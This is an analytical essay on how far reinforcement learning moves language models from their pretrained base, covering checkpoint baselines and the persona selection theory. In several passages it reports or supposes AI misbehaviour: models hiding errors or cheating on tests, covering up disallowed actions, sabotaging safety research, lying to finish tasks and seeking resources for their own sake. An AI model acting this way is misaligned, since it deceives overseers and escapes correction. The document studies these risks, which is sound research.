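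The results on turn limits come closest to measuring a disposition. The trained agent often did worse than the starting model when it had few turns, even though the prompt told it how many were left. When Zhu and colleagues varied the limit during training, the agent's score on the grid task rose from 28.7% to 37.6% with a quarter of the turns. Ordinary training had apparently taught it to rely on fixing mistakes later. This is a working habit, though, and we can infer little from it about the agent's honesty or goals.

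An agent can gain a skill without its dispositions changing in any way that matters for safety. Learning to summarise a long search doesn't give it a reason to deceive anyone. Dispositions can also change without any new skill, because any language model can already write that all the tests passed, and RL needs to change only how often it writes this when they didn't. For example, Xiaomi's coding models increasingly hid errors when no grader examined the quality of their work.

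The scarcity of agent text may still affect a model's dispositions. People have written a lot about honesty and asking permission, but their writing contains few examples of what a conscientious agent does on its 200th turn, when a command is blocked and a test is still failing. If general principles don't carry over well to that situation, the reward probably has more influence on what the agent learns to do. Researchers could test this by adapting Zhu and colleagues' method for matched situations. They would place the pretrained, instruction-tuned and RL-trained versions of a model at the same point in a long episode and record how often each works around the block, reports it or asks for help.

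## Which starting point should the change be measured from?

Newer models rarely have a single starting point. A developer may pretrain a model, teach it to imitate another model that has already been through RL, train several copies with more RL, and then distil those copies into one. RL can look like a minor adjustment or like most of the training's effect, depending on which checkpoint the comparison starts from. The small-update argument depends on comparing the final model with one shaped by human text, and even the pretrained base model now only partly fits that description.

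### From pretraining to a merged model

Pretraining still comes first, and for DeepSeek-V4 it covered 32 to 33 trillion tokens. Many developers follow it with mid-training, in which the model continues to predict the next token, but on selected material such as worked reasoning and agent transcripts. In a cold start, the model then imitates examples to learn to write out its reasoning or use tools.

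In older recipes, one model went through RL on every kind of task. DeepSeek now trains a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist goes through SFT and then RL with GRPO. In the last stage, on-policy distillation trains a single student model to match the token probabilities of all the specialists on outputs the student generates.

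Moonshot made a similar change. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a joint RL stage for the whole model, but Kimi K3 came from nine specialists, one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot built all nine in-house.

The stages also overlap. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes taking a quarter of the SFT tokens from the mid-training data of another project, K2 Horizon, to preserve the base models' existing abilities. A checkpoint labelled "after SFT" can therefore include more mid-training.

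### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero has an unusually clear baseline because its RL began directly from a base model and produced the whole rise in its AIME score. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages.

The cold-start examples for R1 came from R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero attempted thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable attempts. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek followed this cold start with RL on reasoning, another round of SFT on a broader mixture, and a final round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

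Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give each checkpoint's scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 (%) | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, at the start of R1-Zero's training | 15.6 | – | – |
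| R1-Zero, after RL on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after the cold start | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after broader SFT | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, after the final RL | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Measured from the base model, R1's training added 64 points on AIME. Measured from the cold-start checkpoint, it added 21, of which 15 came from the first round of RL. The cold start supplied the other 43 points without any RL on R1's own weights. But the reasoning it taught had come from R1-Zero, which had learned it through RL. A comparison that begins at the cold-start checkpoint therefore counts much of RL's effect as part of the starting model. (The base model's score may understate its ability, since it had no practice with the required format, so some of the 43 points could reflect an ability it already had.)

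The final round of RL added only 1.7 points on AIME but 25.5 on AlpacaEval. R1 also scored below R1-Zero on some tests, including graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), so the longer pipeline didn't simply add to what R1-Zero could do.

Some of R1's apparent personality came from its cold-start examples rather than from pretraining or RL. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person while reasoning, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek chose the first-person style for those examples because users found it more engaging. DeepSeek also warns that the style could lead people to trust the model too much, and that such vivid reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

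### Habits copied from RL-trained models

R1's outputs soon became training data for other models. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists several public fine-tuning sets built from its reasoning, ranging from 1,000 to 1.4 million examples. Many of these sets reuse material from each other, which makes it hard to trace where a model's training examples came from.

This kind of distillation can have a larger effect than RL on the same base model. DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL alone and reached 50% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's SFT on R1's outputs took the same base model to 72.6%. The distilled model's count of RL steps is zero, even though its way of reasoning came from R1, which had been through a great deal of RL.

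ProRL shows how long these chains can be. Its starting model was trained on text from R1, whose cold start used text from R1-Zero. So at least three rounds of RL, one for R1-Zero and two for R1, had shaped the model before ProRL began.

Comparisons of weights depend on the baseline too. Shen and colleagues examined a public model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, whose RL stage left 69.9% of the weights unchanged at bfloat16 precision. That makes the RL look like a small change, but the SFT before it had left only 0.6% of the base model's weights unchanged. RL would rarely return a weight to its original value, so the finished model probably shares almost no weights with the base. A KL divergence measured only across the RL stage would also leave out the change from SFT.

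### How DeepSeek-V4 reverses the KL term

*DeepSeek-V4* says that on-policy distillation entirely replaced the mixed RL stage of DeepSeek's earlier pipeline. More than ten specialists act as teachers, and the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The student learns mainly from the specialist that suits the task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem.

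The KL penalty in RLHF pulled a model toward its state before RL, but this KL term pulls the student toward models that have already had RL, so a low value means the student has taken on the results of that RL. Suppose a base model begins a sentence with "Wait" 1% of the time and a specialist does so 30% of the time. A student that starts out matching the base model has a divergence of 0.31 nats from the specialist. Perfect distillation reduces that figure to zero and raises the student's divergence from the base model from zero to 0.78 nats.

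The two uses of KL divergence are closely related. For any reference policy,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_E)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

Minimising the left side is the same as maximising a reward with a KL penalty whose coefficient is 1. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the specialist and its probability under the reference policy, which here is the base model. Distillation therefore still formally includes a penalty for leaving the base model. But the reward fully offsets the penalty for moving to the specialist, so the best possible student is a copy of the specialist. Distillation keeps the student close to the base model only if the specialist is still close to it after RL.

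Developers usually estimate the divergence from the one token the student sampled. *IQuest-Q1* uses this method with four specialists and limits how much any one token counts. DeepSeek instead compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, because the single-token estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable.

*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of teacher for small models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1: models of the student's own size with further RL, and larger models. The larger teachers scored higher on benchmarks but passed on little, while students of the RL-trained teachers improved substantially. The RL-trained teachers corrected the student most strongly at the openings of sentences and at steps that direct the reasoning. The larger teachers put relatively more of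 their strongest corrections on technical content, such as digits. Distillation therefore seems well suited to passing on the kind of habits that RL creates.

In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a student model can closely match its teacher and still lose abilities it had before distillation. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B with RL on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On the easier benchmarks, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder contests, the students scored an average of 8.6 points below their starting model, and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

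The team classed a benchmark as outside the training distribution if any of the three teachers had dropped to 97% of the starting score or less, so by definition at least one teacher had lost ground on each of these benchmarks. A test with Qwen3-32B as the teacher is more convincing, because the student lost 3.0 points on the hard contests even though this teacher was better at them than the student. A comparison with the teachers on the easier benchmarks would have missed these losses. Wang and colleagues also tried preserving the starting model's behaviour during distillation, much as the old KL penalty did, and this raised scores on five of eight benchmarks outside the training distribution.

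It is less clear whether distillation moves a model further than RL. Wang and colleagues found that distillation changed the weights less on average than RL, while Shen and colleagues found that it changed them substantially more. The results may differ because the teachers did. Shen and colleagues distilled a separate 32-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, whereas many of Wang and colleagues' teachers were only one RL run away from the student's starting point.

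### The same RL can look large or small

Researchers call several kinds of model "base", so these comparisons are easy to misread. The "base" in Wang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 79% on the hard contests, so it was almost certainly the post-trained release of Qwen3-8B. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares an RL-trained version of Tülu 3.1 with a "base" that had already been through SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses without a separate reward model. After 2,400 steps of RL, the model did better than this starting point with 16 attempts at a problem and worse with 256. This result shows how RL changed an assistant, but not how either model compares with the pretrained one.

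SWE-2 is the clearest case of RL applied to a model already trained with RL. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) says that its starting model, Kimi K3, "had already undergone extensive RL for agentic coding", but a chart in the announcement labels K3 the base model.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 (%) | SWE-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 |
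| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 |

SWE-2 scored about 5 points higher on each test than K3, its starting point, which is a fair estimate of what Cognition's own RL contributed. But K3's nine specialists had each been through RL, so even if SWE-2 behaves almost exactly like K3, that isn't evidence that SWE-2 behaves like a model of human text.

Cognition also reports that SWE-2 behaves differently from its previous model, SWE-1.7. At medium effort, SWE-1.7 typically took 48 steps before it made a substantive change to the code, while SWE-2 typically takes 18 (both figures are medians). It is also more willing to look for another route when the obvious one is blocked. In one case, a tool it needed was unavailable, so it rebuilt the missing data from Slack messages it was allowed to read. These habits are closer to dispositions than benchmark scores are. However, SWE-1.7 came from a different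 starting model about a third the size of K3, so comparing SWE-2 with it can't separate the effects of Cognition's RL from habits that K3 already had.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, shows how the starting checkpoint affects the apparent size of RL's effect. The team ran 1,000 steps of RL on a 7-billion-parameter model, once from its SFT checkpoint and once from its DPO checkpoint. The DPO version generally finished ahead. On AIME 2025, though, RL did little to improve the DPO version further, and the SFT version nearly caught up with it, so the gain from RL looked larger when it began from SFT.

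### Measuring change at each stage

A few studies use open models to measure how much each training stage changes a model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident wrong answers in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. After the final RL stage, 3.83% of the model's answers were confident and wrong, 13.7 times the base model's rate but only 37% above the DPO checkpoint's. Those ratios imply rates of about 0.28% for the base model and 2.8% after DPO, so RL accounts for roughly 1 of the 3.6 percentage points added since pretraining.

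*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B recalls information from its context. The base model failed 194 times out of 400. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, then only slightly further, to 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found a similar pattern in how personas affect OLMo 3. SFT changed those effects by 89% of their earlier size and DPO by 87%, while the final stage barely changed them.

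These results support the view that RL changes a model less than the stages before it, but only for recipes where RL is a fairly brief last step. They don't cover runs like Xiaomi's or models merged from RL-trained specialists. When RL began directly from a pretrained OLMo 3 model, 2,400 steps of training on code lowered its recall of ten items from 59% to 51%, although the training didn't target that skill.

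Checkpoints from a single pipeline can't fully separate the effects of each stage, because every stage starts from a model the previous one has already changed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths. After SFT, the models get DPO alone, RL alone, both in either order, or neither. Comparing these paths can show, for example, whether RL shifts a model's values only when it follows DPO. Training every combination would be too expensive for the largest models.

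### AI-written text in the base model

Even R1-Zero, which had no cold start, didn't begin from a pure model of human writing. DeepSeek pretrained its base model only on web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic text, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's post-trained models. It acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those answers indirectly, and gives no figure for their share of the data.

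Even a small share of chatbot text in the pretraining data could matter. Suppose a habit appears in 0.1% of answers written by people and 50% of answers written by chatbots, and chatbots wrote 2% of the answers in the pretraining data. A base model that copies this mixture will show the habit in about 1.1% of its answers, 11 times the human rate. Training it to show the habit every time would take 4.5 nats of divergence from the base model, compared with 6.9 nats from a model that copies only the human answers. In a prompt laid out like a chatbot conversation, the base model might already show the habit close to half the time, because chatbots wrote most of the text in that format.

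Some developers deliberately add agent transcripts to pretraining, which has the same effect. The influence can also build up over generations of models, because RL shapes one model's outputs and those outputs enter the next model's pretraining data.

RL could also become part of pretraining. For example, a developer might reward a model for reasoning that helps it predict the next words of an ordinary document. If RL began early in pretraining, the last checkpoint without any RL might be too undertrained to be a useful reference.

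### Choosing a baseline

Different questions call for different starting points.

| Compare the finished model with | Useful for finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text from before chatbots | Distance from human writing | Few exist, and none matches a current model in other respects |
| The pretrained base model | The total effect of later training | Its data may include AI-written text |
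| The model after mid-training | The effect of post-training | It may already imitate RL-trained models |
| The cold-start checkpoint | The effect of the model's own RL | It leaves out habits copied from other models |
| The specialists | How well the merger worked | Agreement may hide losses they share with the student |
| The last release that went through safety tests | Whether the old results are likely to hold | Small changes can add up over many releases |

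Evaluating the small-update argument requires two of these baselines. To check whether a model still resembles an imitator of people, researchers need to compare it with the earliest available checkpoint and know who or what wrote the pretraining text. The last tested release is the right baseline for checking whether developers can learn about new models from experiments on older ones. Each release in a series could be close to the one before it and the final model could still be far from human text, as in the example of a behaviour that RL increased in three stages.

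The earliest checkpoint is also the hardest to compare with. A base model has had little training on an assistant's format, so formatting differences could account for most of its KL divergence from the finished model on ordinary chat prompts. Giving the base model a few examples of the format would reduce this problem. Researchers could also measure specific behaviours instead of token probabilities, an approach that would work even when two models tokenize text differently.

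For such comparisons, a developer would have to release a checkpoint from the end of each stage, including the specialist models. It would also have to disclose which models wrote each stage's training text, whether those models had been through RL, and the number of steps, the KL penalty and any resets of the reference model for each RL run. The OLMo and Tülu teams already publish checkpoints from several stages, and one OLMo 3 release includes checkpoints from within an RL run. DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 but published only scores for the three checkpoints in between, so outsiders can compare the abilities of those checkpoints but can't run new tests of their behaviour.

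Checkpoints of a specialist model from just before and just after its RL would be a particularly useful pair. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) uses such a pair in its training method, with the earlier checkpoint as the reference and the later one as the teacher. Comparing the two would show which choices RL had made more likely, before distillation mixed those choices with what the student learned from other teachers. A company that won't release its weights could run these comparisons itself and publish the results, provided it says exactly which checkpoints it used.

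## Can a model's character still be predicted from its pretraining?

Comparing checkpoints shows how far a model has moved, but the small-update argument also requires a reason to expect its character to stay recognisable. The best-developed reason is the persona selection model, a theory from three researchers at Anthropic. According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training refines one of them. There is good evidence that an assistant's character draws on pretraining, but much less that pretraining still predicts a model's behaviour after a great deal of RL.

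### One character among many

To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what the characters want. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a Claude base model completes a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks et al. call any character that a model can simulate in this way a persona.

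On this view, a chat assistant is also a character. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training refines the Assistant's personality, preferences and goals, which largely determine how the chat assistant behaves.

Much of the evidence comes from training that had surprising side effects. Models trained to write insecure code also began to say they wanted to harm people. According to the theory, the training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would write such code, and some of those people are malicious. The models didn't show this wider change when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names began to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century.

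One critic objected that these explanations were made after the results were known. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so the theory could just as easily have explained a model that stayed harmless. One proponent replied that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training. Suppose 1% of the characters a model might be playing are malicious, and they write insecure code half the time, compared with 5% of the time for the others. One piece of insecure code then raises the chance that the character is malicious from 1% to about 9%. The reply explains the direction of the change but not its size, and predictions made before the experiments would have been better evidence.

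In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity linked to evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in Olmo 3 7B at 17 points in its pretraining. For each trait, they had the model write as a character with the trait and as its opposite, then subtracted the average activity in the second case from the average in the first. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activity made the model show more of the trait. Usable patterns appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones still worked on the finished model after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

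This is good evidence that post-training reuses concepts from pretraining. It is weaker evidence about character, because a model can represent cruelty in the same way throughout training while becoming more or less cruel. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training only tunes a persona's "volume", but how strongly a model expresses a harmful persona matters a great deal for safety. In their tests, DPO suppressed the harmful traits most and RLVR added little. We can't infer from this what a much longer RL stage would do.

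### Why the theory might keep working

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect an assistant to remain persona-like. One is close to the selection premise: post-training may mostly elicit abilities the model already has. They describe this view as poorly understood and cite conflicting evidence. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. (The experiments on reasoning and agents in earlier sections are similarly mixed.)

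The other reason is that reusing a character is an easy way to fit the training data. A pretrained model can already simulate people with all sorts of goals, and post-training mostly rewards things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. RL can build a new agent without any human examples, as it did with programs that taught themselves chess and Go, but adjusting one of those simulated people should be easier. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

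Reuse could still hold if elicitation failed. A model might learn many new skills through RL and apply them all as the same character.

The authors expect elicitation to become a weaker reason to predict a model's character from its pretraining as post-training grows. A massive increase in post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona, and would make them less like their base models generally. The authors are less sure that reuse will weaken. It might fail if developers trained models for work very unlike what people do, such as directly running hundreds of factories or interpreting data from industrial sensors. But pretraining data now includes a lot of text about earlier AI assistants, which gives new models an existing character to build on.

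Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but the authors write that they "have not intuitively found" that the theory became a worse predictor. This is an informal judgement by people who developed the theory and work closely with the models. They report no count of correct and incorrect predictions, and no comparison between models with different amounts of RL. Their judgement is some evidence against a sudden, obvious failure in the models they used, but they could easily have missed a gradual decline or a change that appears only in rare situations. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, acknowledges the worry that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like.

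Lindsey (2026), a co-author of the theory, has since reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Neither fact refutes the theory, since people also think silently and hide their mistakes. But these changes make the question harder to settle, because when less of a model's reasoning is visible, researchers have less evidence of what kind of character, if any, is behind its actions.

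### What critics expect from heavier RL

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, asked what would happen once RL used more compute than pretraining. In his scenario, developers first succeed in training a model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Long training on agent tasks then gradually distorts that identity. The model might stop counting a convenient falsehood as dishonest, or decide that finishing a task justifies a lie. It might first seek information and resources to help people, and later seek them for their own sake.

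One of the authors asked whether Kokotajlo meant that the Assistant would still be there in some form, but would grow less and less like any persona in the pretraining data, much as mammals' forelimbs came to differ from those of their common ancestor. Kokotajlo said yes.

Both sides of that exchange can accept that RL starts from the Assistant and modifies it, but they still disagree about whether the result stays close enough to human characters for pretraining to predict it. The forelimb comparison doesn't settle this, because a bat's wing and a whale's flipper have the same basic bones, but nobody could have predicted either animal's way of life from their ancestor's leg.

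A forum post, *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, makes the stronger claim that the persona account "completely breaks" under strong RL, though it leaves open how much RL that would take. Its example is a model trained on the writing of rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice. Supervised fine-tuning can make the model write more like Alice, but RL rewards whatever works, including strategies that none of the three would use. The post's main evidence is that heavy RL can make a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful to how it reaches its answers.

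DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes switched between languages. This shows that RL can produce text unlike ordinary human writing, but it doesn't show that the model's values changed. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or only as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's answer. If it is only a calculation, the theory doesn't predict whether the reasoning will stay readable.

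Other critics argue that RL is necessary for the most powerful abilities. One example is an AI that invents a new kind of business and builds it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Developers couldn't train it by imitation, because no founder can write down every thought and a new plan wouldn't appear in existing data. If this is right, the systems that RL changes most will also be the most capable ones, which matter most for safety.

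One of these critics also argues that pretraining has lost influence because a prompt's exact wording matters much less than it used to. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) also finds a link between post-training and how sensitive a model is to persona prompts. But if post-training had firmly selected one persona, the model should also be harder to push into another, so this observation fits both views.

Defenders of the theory reply that RL builds on agency the model already has. Predicting what people write requires predicting how they pursue goals, so most of a base model's capacity for agency lies in its simulated characters. RL would then expand that capacity instead of creating a separate agent. Defenders also point out that current assistants know things no person in the training data knew, such as the exact syntax for calling their tools, but otherwise still behave like characters who happen to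 have that knowledge.

This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman skill must come with an alien character. It is less convincing as a forecast, because it explains where a model's agency comes from but not how much RL can change it. Marks and colleagues also describe how a model could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a user's attention, even if no persona wants to do that.

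Deception could arise in the same way. A model might be able to play both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know. The user is misled either way, but in the second case there is no dishonest character for researchers to find.

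### Skills, values and rare choices

Both sides sometimes infer too much from how far RL has moved a model. A model can learn a new skill without acquiring new values, as with the agents that learned to summarise their searches. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona partly by values that stay consistent while behaviour varies with the situation. Under this definition, a model could become far better at programming and keep its persona.

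In an OpenAI experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of RL compute, so the amount of training could not explain differences between them. One trained only on ordinary RL data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty tests showed a statistically clear improvement and three a clear decline.

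In another version, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on code and for deceptive reasoning.

These results support parts of both views. When a reward for honesty about medicine also reduces cheating in code, training has probably changed a general trait, as the persona theory would predict. But the two models behaved differently despite having the same starting point and the same amount of RL. That difference came from what the RL rewarded, so nobody could have predicted it from pretraining alone. General traits are also only part of the explanation, since scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11 across a range of OpenAI models.

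*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how far models can diverge when the reward has no fixed standard. Zhong ran GRPO 60 times on Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, and let it choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. All the runs used the same prompts in the same order, but half worded the request for a reward differently. After 600 steps, the models were all somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one sounded like a loyal Party member, and another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense.

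Most of these characters are recognisable from human writing, so pretraining probably supplied the range of possibilities, but it didn't determine which one each run would produce. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and developers don't normally let a model reward itself without any criteria. Even so, we can know that an assistant's character comes from pretraining without being able to predict which character it will be.

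A human-like character is also not necessarily a safe one. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, which are familiar traits of human and fictional villains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises a related concern that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's personas, the Assistant may inherit values its developers never intended.

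A low average KL divergence can accompany a large change in rare situations, so supporters of the small-update argument would be wrong to infer unchanged values from it. Suppose an agent has a chance to hide a serious failure in one task in 1,000. Before RL it hides the failure once in 10,000 such chances, and afterwards once in 100. The average KL divergence across all tasks would be only about 0.00004 nats, far too small to notice in a typical comparison, but the expected number of hidden failures over a million tasks would rise from 0.1 to 10.

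### Observations that would separate the views

Many worrying behaviours fit both accounts. An AI might seek power because it is playing an ambitious character, or because RL has given it a goal that isn't part of any character. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to look for evidence that fits only one of them.

| What to observe | If pretrained personas still predict behaviour | If RL has moved beyond them |
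|---|---|---|
| Predictions made from the base model before testing | They stay accurate as RL increases | They become less accurate |
| Side effects of training a narrow habit | They follow traits that go together in human writing | They follow whatever strategies earned reward |
| A lie detector trained on simulated human characters | It also detects the AI's deception | It misses some of that deception |
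| Internal features missing from the base model | They stay rare and have limited effects | They multiply and drive important choices |

The most direct way to test the impression of 2025 would be to train copies of one base model with increasing amounts of RL, keeping the types of task and the share of training on values the same. Before testing the copies, researchers would give the base model a description of the Assistant and record what it predicts the Assistant would do in difficult situations. If those predictions were less accurate for copies with more RL, that would support the critics. A second set of copies could have the same amount of RL but different rewards, as in the OpenAI experiment, to show how much the content of training matters.

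Measuring values in ordinary use would help less. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and reduced thousands of expressed values to four scales, such as emotional warmth versus rigour. Releases can be compared on these scales, but each Claude model had somewhat different character training, so differences between them can't be attributed to the amount of RL. Ordinary conversations also rarely give a model the chance to do something harmful that would help it complete its task.

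Marks and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the post-trained model. But they warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret, in which case current methods would miss some of what RL adds.

A coin-flip experiment shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

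Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even when it wasn't writing the Assistant's lines. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The preference is harmless here either way. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need a case where the Assistant's known values favour one outcome and the rewards used in RL favour another.
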